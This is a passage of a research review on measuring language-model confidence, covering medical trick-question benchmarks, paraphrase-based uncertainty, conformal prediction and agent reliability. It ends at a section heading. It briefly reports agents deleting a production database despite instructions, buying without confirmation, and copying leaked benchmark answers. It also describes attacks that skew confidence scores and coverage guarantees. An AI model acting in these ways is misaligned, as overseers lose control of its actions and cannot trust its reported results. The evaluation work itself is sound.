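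Some of the drop could also come from how licensing exams are written. They rarely have "none of the others" as the correct answer, so a model may have learned to avoid it. An evaluator could check this by telling the models that the option is sometimes correct and seeing whether the drop shrinks, or by asking the questions without options. If a model suggests reassurance when it has no options to choose from, the format caused its error. No doctors took the modified test, so we also don't know how much harder the change makes the questions for people.

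The two reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, which suggests that reasoning helps, but a later result suggests otherwise. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on a large collection of medical tests at different levels of reasoning effort. More effort raised scores on all but two of the tests, and one of those two was a test of recognising when "none of the above" is correct.

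Even if habit explains most of the drop, the failure matters in any software that makes a model choose from a fixed list. For example, a model that sorts patients' messages into categories will sometimes receive a message that fits none of them. The study is weaker evidence about models that can answer freely.

### A patient with no brain

The second design uses new questions instead of altered ones. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions that each contain a familiar cue pointing to a wrong answer. The cues are meant to trigger what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, in which a habitual method can stop someone from seeing a better one.

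The questions make the familiar answer wrong in three ways. Some pair a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. Others leave out something the doctor needs to know, and the right answer is to find it out before acting. A third kind gives a test result near the usual cut-off for treatment and a reason that cut-off does not apply to the patient.

In one question, a patient who has no brain is lethargic and has an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The patient takes anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting and so make bleeding more likely. Medical texts often describe anticoagulants leading to a bleed in the brain, so that is the familiar answer, but it is impossible for this patient.

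A patient without a brain cannot have a brain bleed, and the abnormal EEG is not a sign of anything new, since nobody would expect a normal one. The lethargy could be recent or long-standing, so the right answer is to ask about the patient's history before considering treatment. GPT-4o instead treated the abnormal EEG as a sign of a possible haemorrhage.

(The paper's version of the argument goes from "no brain" to "no intracranial haemorrhage", which isn't quite right. Intracranial means anywhere inside the skull, and blood can collect there outside the brain. This doesn't rescue GPT-4o's reasoning, which relied on the EEG.)

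Another question involves measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. o1 proposed a special forehead cuff, which does not exist, and DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake. In a third question, GPT-4o failed to choose the obvious first step with a patient who seems unconscious, which is to try to wake them.

Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Most of the others scored lower, and several did no better than guessing, which would give about 20%. Three models trained specifically for medicine scored close to zero because their replies went off topic, so their results are weak evidence about the Einstellung effect. Although o1 leads Vals AI's MedQA leaderboard, it got less than half of these questions right.

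### Confidence from 15 runs

Kim and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how often its answers to the same question agreed. They asked each model every question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to 10 days between runs. None of the patients are babies, so the change has no medical significance, but it can make the output vary. A second version of the measure uses entropy, which also reflects how the remaining answers are spread over the other options.

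The best models were overconfident by both measures, and smaller models were more overconfident. Accuracy and Brier scores were much better on 254 conventional questions about clinical knowledge, so the models' confidence was less reliable on the set of questions they got wrong more often.

Kim and colleagues, like Akimitsu, used a temperature of zero where they could, which probably made the overconfidence look worse. At that setting, repeated answers tend to agree even if the model gives two options similar probabilities. Some of the agreement might have disappeared at a higher temperature.

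Kim and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. They called a model "confidently incorrect" on a question if it was right in at most 4 of the 15 runs, and "confidently correct" if it was right in at least 11. With those cut-offs, a 90% confidence interval for the model's success rate lies entirely on one side of 50%. DeepSeek-R1 was confidently correct on nine of the questions, confidently incorrect on eight (40%), and neither on three.

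These labels describe how often R1 was right, not how much its answers agreed with each other. A model could be right four times and spread its other 11 answers over several options. It would count as confidently incorrect, even though the low agreement would give a user some warning. The Brier scores are better evidence of wrong answers with high agreement because they use agreement directly.

### Errors that repeat

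If a model answers each of 100 questions 15 times, and its most common answer to each is taken as final, agreement among the 15 answers can't be used to detect an error that the model makes every time.

| What happens over 15 runs | Questions | Final answers right | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer every time | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| The same wrong answer every time | 30 | 0 | 1.0 |
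| Eight runs for one answer, seven for another | 20 | 10 | 0.53 |

The model gets 40 of the 100 questions wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it declines to answer the 20 questions on which its answers are split, and its error rate on the other 80 is 37.5%, an improvement of only 2.5 points. A stricter threshold would not help, because the 30 repeated errors already have the highest possible confidence. AUROC is 0.54, barely above chance.

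More runs give a better estimate of how often the model chooses an answer, but not of how likely that answer is to be right. Taking a majority vote can increase the error rate. If a model chooses one wrong option 60% of the time and the right one 40%, a vote over 15 runs is wrong about 79% of the time. Rewording the question between runs has the same weakness if every wording keeps the misleading cue.

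A different model might catch the error. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) added contradictions to 40 cases and tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In five cases, only GPT-5 abandoned a judgement it had previously got right, so any of the other three would have disagreed with it. But models can share mistakes. R1 and o1 both answered "the forehead" to the question about the amputated limb, so checking one against the other would have missed the error.

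Reordering a question's answer options can also reveal instability that identical runs miss. Warner and colleagues ran mARC-QA three times with the options in different orders, and Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 points apart, compared with 2 points when the order was fixed. For GPT-5.1, shuffling increased the gap only from 3 points to 5. Grok 4's answers to some questions therefore depended on where the options appeared.

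### Five doctors and the answer key

Only five physicians took the test: three in internal medicine, one paediatrician and one neurologist. They took it online with a two-hour limit. Their average score has a standard error of 5.3 points. If that reflects the spread among the five, the 95% confidence interval for the average score of similar doctors runs from about 51% to 81%, and R1's 52% is just inside it. Kim and colleagues found that the physicians did significantly better than every model, but that conclusion is safer for these five than for doctors in general.

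The five physicians who took the test missed about a third of the answers, even though at least two of three physicians had to judge each question reasonable for a new medical graduate. Either the misleading cues work on doctors too, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or some answers in the key are debatable.

R1 was decisive on 17 of the 20 questions that most physicians missed. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions were not faulty, since ambiguous questions should have made R1 waver. This argument may rule out ambiguity, but it does not rule out a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the right answer will look confidently incorrect, and so will the doctors who agree with it. Such errors would show up among the eight questions that both R1 and most physicians missed. Kim and colleagues inspected these and found no systematic flaws, but a check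 by people who had not written the test would be more convincing, since many questions in Humanity's Last Exam needed correcting even after expert review.

Some wrong answers on mARC-QA may also reflect habits learned from ordinary exams. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information. Ordinary exam questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, so a model may have learned to ignore such an option, just as it may avoid "none of the others". mARC-QA also doesn't pair each question with an ordinary version for comparison. Although Kim and colleagues kept the required knowledge basic, a model that misses a question could therefore lack a fact rather than be misled by the cue.

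They also wrote the questions to exploit a weakness they expected to find, and acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases. A score of 52% therefore gives no estimate of how often a model would be wrong in a clinic. It does show that the models had a weakness that neither their success on exams nor the consistency of each model's answers revealed.

### Answering without the picture

Models can also get a familiar answer right for the wrong reason. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) tested six models on medical questions that come with images. They picked out 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, then removed the images.

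| Model | Right with image (%) | Right without image (%) | Without image, one wrong option replaced by "Unknown" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 45.7 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Random guessing would score 20%, so four of these models were using something other than the image. They may have memorised some of the questions, many of which are online, or learned which diagnoses are usually correct in such quizzes. GPT-4o scored worst because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor should do. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, GPT-5 would score about −25 per 100 questions, assuming it answered them all, while a model that always declined would score zero.

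The last column is the most relevant to uncertainty reporting. With "Unknown" as an option, the models no longer had to guess, but three of the four that had been guessing picked the original answer more often. (The paper's text describes an improvement in every model, but o3 got worse.) Gu and colleagues conclude that the models treated "Unknown" as one more option to eliminate. They also suggest that the models became more confident, but this is speculation because they did not measure confidence.

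Gu and colleagues' evidence on the order of the answer options is weaker, because both changes they measured are small enough to be random. Without images, shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points (10 questions), which they attribute to shortcuts. With images, shuffling raised it by 4.6 points (8 questions), which they think may be random variation.

In the test closest to mARC-QA, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The models may have stuck to the familiar answer, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may be harder to read, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model kept the old answer or chose another wrong one.

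### Paired cases and newer models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, count only the errors in which a model keeps the old answer. They built 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair is almost identical to the first, but the details that distinguish one disease from another have changed, so the diagnosis changes too. Their main measure is

$$\text{trap rate} = \frac{\text{pairs with the first case right and the same diagnosis given to the second}}{\text{pairs with the first case right}}$$

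If a model diagnoses 80 of 100 first cases correctly and repeats the diagnosis in the altered versions of 20 of those 80, its trap rate is 25%. The calculation leaves out cases where the model missed the first diagnosis, which removes some of the errors due to missing knowledge. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs of cases and accepted 96.1%.

Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and describe the trap rates of the leading ones as severe. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, it overlooked the changed details. In others it mentioned them but didn't analyse them enough, or explained them away and kept the first diagnosis. Three models, including GPT-5, had checked the pairs during construction, and at least two had to agree that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. GPT-5 therefore probably approved many of the cases it later got wrong. If so, it could recognise the right diagnosis when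 asked to check it but did not reach it on its own.

These results extend the evidence beyond the 2024 models in the original mARC-QA study. Warner and colleagues also ran that test on 61 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models averaged 36.8%, compared with 78.4% on MedQA. Many of them are small, so the average can't be compared with R1's 52% and doesn't show how the strongest models did. The mARC-QA questions have also been public since the study came out, so later models may have trained on them.

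Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data to AI developers, compared the scores of models from mid-2026 on a public set of medical image questions and on 200 new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the public set and 64.7% on the new questions, while Claude Opus 5 scored 79.8% and 64.1%. Familiarity with the public questions could explain the difference, but the new questions may just be harder. They were also not designed to mislead.

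## Using stability under rewording as a measure of confidence

Testers can expose brittle reasoning by rewording a question or adding a misleading cue, but they need the right answer to compare with the model's. When a model is in use, nobody has the right answer to check against. A system can still change the question in these ways and lower its confidence if the model's answer changes. If a model answers 18 to the rolls problem but 11 when poppy seeds are mentioned, a user can tell that at least one answer is wrong without solving the problem.

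The simplest methods based on this idea ask the same question again without changing anything. Others reword the question, suggest a wrong answer or disturb the numbers inside the model.

### Asking the same question again

Sample agreement is hard to compute when answers are free text, because a model can give the same answer in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy for this purpose in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The method draws several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the groups are:

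$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of group *c*, which can be estimated from its share of the answers. Suppose five replies to the rolls problem are "18", "18", "eighteen", "18 rolls" and "11". There are four different answers if we count them as strings, and the entropy is 1.33. There are two if we count them by meaning, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50. The entropy would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed.

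In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) measure answer instability, the entropy of the final answers that a program extracts from five replies. They do not group the answers by meaning. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts: 50 school maths problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a strict format, such as listing three colours as a JSON array. AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o, which made few errors, to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

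Arana and colleagues conclude that instability does about as well as semantic entropy. But their version of semantic entropy groups answers by exact match after standardizing their format. They acknowledge that on these tasks it is functionally the same as instability, so the comparison is close to testing a measure against itself.

The results also varied by task, with an AUROC of 0.96 for the format instructions but only 0.68 for maths and 0.66 for multiple choice. On the format instructions, the program recorded only whether each reply obeyed the instruction, so the "answers" were pass/fail marks. A developer who has such a program can run it on the reply and doesn't need a confidence score. The two lower figures are a better guide to how well repeated answers can measure confidence when nobody can check them.

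### Rewording the question between answers

Repeating the same question doesn't reveal an error that a model makes every time, as many models did on the misleading medical questions. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead spread the runs over several paraphrases of each question. In one run, a model might be asked who was British prime minister after Arthur Balfour, and in another, who succeeded Balfour as prime minister. They used the first 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

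Cox and colleagues measured disagreement by converting each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar answers, and computing the variance across answers. They describe their results as calibration, but they report AUROC, which measures discrimination. Their table compares 12 answers to one wording with two answers to each of six wordings.

| Model | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
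|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.835 | 0.864 | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 7B, base version | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.778 | 0.779 |

For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, one answer to each of six wordings gave an AUROC of 0.849, higher than 12 answers to a single wording. With 12 answers, paraphrasing also raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.801 to 0.820. The tests used three old models and included no reasoning problems.

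The base model, which has had no post-training, gained almost nothing from paraphrases. Cox and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models more sensitive to wording. In support, they report the share of each model's variance that comes from differences between wordings. With six answers to each of two wordings, this share was 38% for the chat model on TriviaQA and 34% for the base model, compared with the 17% they expect from a model unaffected by wording. However, their formula includes a small constant that gives 50% to any question whose answers don't vary. A model that often repeats the same answer will therefore look sensitive to wording. This could explain much of the excess, so the AUROC results are better evidence for their suggestion.

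Questions sometimes already contain errors when the model receives them. In *DisCal*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a typing error in 30% of the words in GSM8K maths problems but left the numbers unchanged. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 85.7% to 59.1%, while its calibration error rose from 9.7% to 35.8%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence, taken from token probabilities, was about 95% both with and without the typing errors.

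Agreement among five sampled answers was a better warning of errors than token probabilities. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems with the same kind of typos, agreement had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 8.8% for this model, compared with 0.64 and 26.7% for token probabilities. DisCal, which scales down the token probability when the answers disagree, had an AUROC of 0.82 and a calibration error of 5.2%. For GLM-Z1-9B, another open model, agreement alone ranked answers slightly better than DisCal.

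Typos may make a model's answers vary between runs, though Akimitsu's irrelevant passage did not. If so, repeated runs will detect some kinds of brittle reasoning and miss others.

### Suggesting a wrong answer

In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) try to talk a model out of its answer to a question with a fixed list of answers. After the model chooses one, the system asks again with a distractor for each of the other answers. The distractor may be a claim that Wikipedia gives that answer, a question about whether it could be right, or a misleading remark inside the text itself. The user still receives the original answer, but with an adjusted confidence.

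Suppose a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It answers "follows" with a probability of 0.95. When a distractor suggests "contradicts", it switches to that answer with a probability of 0.80. When another suggests "neither", it stays with "follows" at 0.90.

The first quantity, μ, measures how often the model switches, weighted by its confidence in the new answer. With *k* distractors,

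$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer } j \text{ differs from the original}]\; p_j$$

Here μ is 0.80/2, or 0.40. The second quantity, δ, is the change in average confidence. The average with distractors is 0.85, so δ is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. The reliability score is

$$\lambda_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In this case the score is 0.60/0.10 = 6. The system rescales it to between 0 and 10, using the range it found on some labelled questions. If the raw scores there ran from 0 to 40, the rescaled score λ is 1.5. The final confidence is

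$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)}} \times 0.95$$

The system sets α and β to minimise the Brier score on the same labelled questions. With both set to 1, the factor is 0.62 and the confidence falls to 0.59. If the model had kept its answer both times, with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.91, λ would have been 8.3 and the confidence would have stayed at 0.95.

However, the formula can give a high reliability score even when the model switches to both suggested answers. If the model does so with a probability of exactly 0.95 each time, δ is 0, and dividing by ε makes the score enormous.

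Jawad and Caragea tested six models on up to seven datasets, using 1,000 test questions and 200 labelled questions for fitting from each dataset. Most of the datasets involve classifying or comparing texts, though one contains algebra problems. The table gives averages for four of the models, with a range for the three kinds of distractor.

| Model and source of confidence | Datasets | Calibration error before (%) | Calibration error after (%) | Brier score before | Brier score after |
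|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, token probability | 7 | 15.2 | 4.1–4.5 | 0.209 | 0.180–0.181 |
| Qwen3-8B, token probability | 7 | 26.3 | 3.8–5.2 | 0.265 | 0.176–0.181 |
| GPT-4o mini, token probability | 3 | 20.6 | 2.8–4.1 | 0.208 | 0.141–0.148 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, token probability | 3 | 17.5 | 4.3–5.1 | 0.177 | 0.126–0.137 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stated | 5 | 18.0 | 9.5–10.0 | 0.231 | 0.215–0.223 |
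| Qwen3-8B, stated | 5 | 14.8 | 6.3–8.0 | 0.212 | 0.186–0.193 |
| GPT-4o mini, stated | 3 | 11.9 | 10.9–12.2 | 0.176 | 0.174–0.178 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, stated | 3 | 12.7 | 12.3–13.0 | 0.162 | 0.159–0.160 |

The gains with token probabilities are large, but much of the drop in calibration error probably comes from the fitting rather than the distractors. On MSciNLI, a set of scientific sentence pairs, Qwen3-8B's calibration error and Brier score both started at 0.386, which means it was almost 100% confident in every answer and right about 61.4% of the time. Replacing every confidence with 61.4% would remove the calibration error and give a Brier score of 0.237 without any distractors. CaliDist's Brier scores were only slightly better, between 0.226 and 0.234.

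The baselines built on 15 repeated answers had no comparable fitting, but temperature scaling did, since it fits a single number to soften the token probabilities. For Llama, it almost matched CaliDist's Brier score, at 0.182. For Qwen, it barely reduced the calibration error, which is surprising because the model was so uniformly overconfident.

AUROC is a fairer test of the distractors, because multiplying every confidence by the same number would not change it. Jawad and Caragea report that CaliDist raised Qwen's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 on each of four datasets, for example from 0.70 to 0.78 on commonsense questions. Sample agreement scored between 0.51 and 0.53, barely above chance, probably because Qwen nearly always repeated its answer. The distractors seem to have exposed some weak answers that repeated sampling did not.

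CaliDist barely improved the calibration of the two commercial models' stated confidence. One reason is that it can only lower confidence. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible end to a description, Gemini was right about 90% of the time but had a calibration error of 22.6%, so it must have been underconfident. All three kinds of distractor left that error unchanged. For the open models, Jawad and Caragea's table shows that the calibration error of stated confidence rose slightly in a few settings, including all three versions for Qwen on HellaSwag, although they write that the method lowered it in every setting.

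### Disturbing the model's internal state

A model with open weights allows a more direct test. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCPS, which disturbs the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. For each token in an answer, CCPS moves the hidden state in five steps in the direction that lowers that token's probability fastest. It records the effects, including how far the state had to move before a different token became the most likely. A small neural network, trained on answers marked right or wrong, uses these records to estimate the probability that the whole answer is right.

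CCPS was tested on four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. Compared with the strongest earlier method, it reduced calibration error by about 55% and the Brier score by 21% on average, and raised AUROC by 6 points. On MMLU-Pro with Mistral-Small-24B, for example, CCPS had a calibration error of 4.5% and an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 32.2% and 0.60 for LitCab, which trains a small layer to adjust the model's output.

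The gains in discrimination were less consistent on open-ended questions. CCPS still had the lowest calibration errors, but for two of the four models it ranked answers less well than calibration tuning did, which trains a model to judge its own answers. For Qwen2.5-14B, CCPS had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.69 for calibration tuning.

CCPS also tests a narrower kind of stability than rewording. The disturbance comes after the model has read the question and done its reasoning, so only the last step, from hidden state to token probabilities, runs again. A model that subtracts the poppy-seed rolls could therefore keep giving 11 under this test. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the spread of token probabilities before any disturbance was one of the most informative inputs, so part of the trained network's success may come from ordinary token probabilities.

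### Whether the confidence survives a change of prompt

A confidence score could itself be brittle. A model's confidence should stay about the same if it gives the same answer to two versions of a prompt, and should usually change if its answer changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of scoring confidence on eleven models and four sets of factual questions.

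The robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across ten versions of the prompt, counting only versions that led to equivalent answers. A score of 0.98 means that confidence typically varied by 2 percentage points. Stability is calculated the same way, but across equivalent answers to a single prompt. Sensitivity compares the gap in confidence between answers with different meanings to the gap between answers with the same meaning. A sensitivity of 0.07 means that the two gaps differed by 7 percentage points on average.

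These are the averages for five of the methods on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

| Confidence score | Calibration error (%) | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Token probability of the answer | 39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Model judges its own answer true or false | 33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 8 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
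| Probe that reads the question and answer | 14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Nearly every method was highly robust, but confidence can be steady and still wrong. On PopQA, stated confidence was steady but badly calibrated, with an error of 61%. Xia and colleagues also tested only mild changes. They varied the instruction, using versions such as "answer the question" or "provide an answer to the question", and kept the question fixed. They left out versions that changed the answer, which are the cases in which brittle reasoning appears.

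The low sensitivity matters more. A probe that reads only the question can estimate how hard it is, which is enough for good calibration and a high AUROC across many questions. But if a model answers 18 to one wording and 11 to another, the probe gives no basis for choosing between them. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that depended only on question difficulty still had an AUROC of 0.83.

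They excluded methods based on repeated answers because their own measures already need several answers to each question. They point out that such methods would not necessarily do better, since two different answers that appear equally often would get the same confidence.

### A threshold with a guarantee

To act on a confidence score, whatever its source, a system needs a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The system returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. Researchers call this rate coverage, a word they also use for the share of questions a system answers.

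Suppose a developer has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each one, the developer notes the probability that the model gives to the right option. The tenth lowest of these probabilities is 0.42. For a new question *x*, the system keeps every option *y* with a probability of at least 0.42:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : p(y \mid x) \ge 0.42\,\}$$

If the new question is drawn at random from the same pool as the other 99, the probability of its right answer is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The set misses the right answer only if that probability ranks among the ten lowest, which has a 10% chance of happening.

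The argument holds however good or well calibrated the model is, though a poor model gets larger sets. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the old and new questions would be equally probable in any order. This condition fails when a tester searches for questions that the model gets wrong, because those questions are no longer a fair draw. It also fails when users' questions are harder than the developer's. Brom's English thresholds, which guaranteed the accuracy of single answers, failed in other languages for the same reason.

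The guarantee is also only an average over questions. Coverage of 90% could mean 98% on easy questions and 58% on the hardest fifth.

### Losing coverage when the questions stay the same

Exchangeability can fail even if the questions do not change. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) set thresholds while models answered alone, then showed them the same questions with made-up messages from other models. In their illustration, a model gives the right option a probability of 0.55, above the 0.42 threshold for inclusion in the prediction set. When the messages all support a wrong option, the right option falls to 0.25 and the wrong one rises to 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong answer.

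The tests used four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with questions about school science and common misconceptions. The target coverage was 90%. Coverage fell to 74% when every message supported the same wrong answer, and rose slightly above 90% when the messages supported different answers or were all correct.

An attacker can do more damage by choosing which questions to attack. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and attacked only the 10% of questions on which it was least confident. An attacker can find these questions without knowing the right answers. Coverage on them fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. A developer who checks only the average could easily attribute the drop to chance.

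Some systems act alone when the set contains one answer and pass the question to a person when it contains more. Hu and Su found that when the messages changed the combined system's preferred answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer 12% of the time, so the system would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, the figure was 71%. Aiming for 95% coverage reduced the combined system's figure to 2%, but the system then acted alone on fewer questions.

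Ordinary engineering decisions can cause a similar problem. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied settings such as temperature and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Across eight models, four benchmarks and 12 configurations, they found that tests with matching settings can substantially overstate coverage in deployment, by an amount that depended on the model and dataset. A developer who sets a threshold on the full model and then releases a compressed version may therefore lose the coverage guarantee.

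Reweighting can help when the new questions differ from the held-out ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that gives more weight to held-out questions that are close in meaning to the new ones. On MMLU, it achieved better coverage than the standard method when the two sets came from different domains. But Hu and Su argue that such methods cannot fix their case, because the questions are identical and only the model's response to them has changed. A developer could include hostile messages when setting the threshold, but would have to guess what those messages will be like.

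### Attacks on the confidence score

In Hu and Su's experiments, the attacker changes both the answer and the confidence, but an attacker can also change the confidence alone. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, distinguish over-confidence attacks from under-confidence attacks. An over-confidence attack makes the system accept a doubtful case that a person should have checked. An under-confidence attack makes it flag cases as uncertain that it could have handled, so that reviewers have too many to check. Accuracy tests could miss both, because the answers may not change.

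In a study of image classifiers, Ledda and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to fool it, also protects the model's uncertainty estimates. They attribute this to a general drop in the model's confidence, which narrows the range over which an attacker can move it. The model may therefore be underconfident about ordinary images.

It is unclear whether this would work as well for language models, where an attacker changes words instead of making tiny adjustments to pixels. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested attacks on stated confidence that either altered the input or used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. Both kinds seriously distorted the confidence scores, and most of the defences it tested either did not help or made the problem worse.

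## Repeated runs of AI agents: confidence, consistency and rewording

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's database. Its mistakes can take effect before anyone checks them. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases from 2025: Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A confidence threshold could stop some of these actions, but only if the agent's confidence is higher in successful runs than in failed ones and the agent behaves much the same way each time.

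The Princeton team tested this with 15 models dating from early 2024 to spring 2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Two sets of tasks, run five times

The first set, GAIA, has 165 tasks in which an agent must find a short factual answer by browsing the web, reading files or running code. People get over 90% of them right. In the second, τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works for an airline and talks to a simulated customer who wants, say, an earlier flight. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the main results use the other 26.

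Each agent attempted every task five times with the original instructions. Models without a reasoning mode ran at a temperature of zero, so their remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this setting may make agents look more reliable than they would be at others.

The team then had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In other runs, software made some of the agent's tool calls fail, or changed the data format so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". After finishing a task, the agent reviewed its whole history and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because people who use commercial models through standard interfaces have no access to the models' internals.

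Agents could also cheat on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, describes a file that contained the answers, a file path that revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers on the web, which agents often went straight to. The team closed these loopholes for the final version. An agent that copies an answer will look accurate, consistent and justifiably confident, so such leaks can distort most of the study's measures.

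### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures how predictably an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2p_1-1)^2 + (2p_2-1)^2 + \cdots + (2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

Here *T* is the number of tasks, $p_1$ is the share of runs in which the agent completed the first task, and so on. If the agent succeeds in three of five runs of a task, *p* is 0.6 and the task scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. Four successes score 0.36. If it fails all five times, *p* is 0 and the score is (−1)² = 1, the same as for five successes.

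An agent that always fails gets a perfect outcome consistency score by design. If an agent always fails at refunds, a company can avoid using it for refunds, but if it fails at random, the company can't tell which tasks to withhold. Because a high score can reflect constant failure, it is only meaningful alongside accuracy. In Princeton's final table, which combines both benchmarks, the agent with the lowest accuracy (16.7%) has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. Consistency scores in the table range from 0.55 to 0.87.

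The formula gives scores that are somewhat too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.20, because chance sometimes produces four or five matching results.

An earlier version of the formula had a more serious flaw. It gave 0 to any task whose runs didn't all succeed or all fail, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. Several readers spotted the mistake and Princeton corrected it, so consistency scores from the preprint can't be compared with the final ones.

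Some of the final figures also seem to come from fewer than five runs. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%. Five runs of 26 tasks can't produce that figure, because the nearest possible values for 130 attempts are 79.2% and 80.0%. Three runs can, with 62 successes in 78 attempts. The model's consistency score of 0.829 is also possible with three runs but not with five, and the same is true of GPT-5.2's figures.

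Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order of those actions. Across the 15 agents, the average score was 0.84 for using the same mix of actions and 0.70 for using the same sequence. Part of this gap is built in, since two runs with the same sequence must have the same mix, but not the other way round. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, and so vary more between runs.

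### Paraphrases and tool faults

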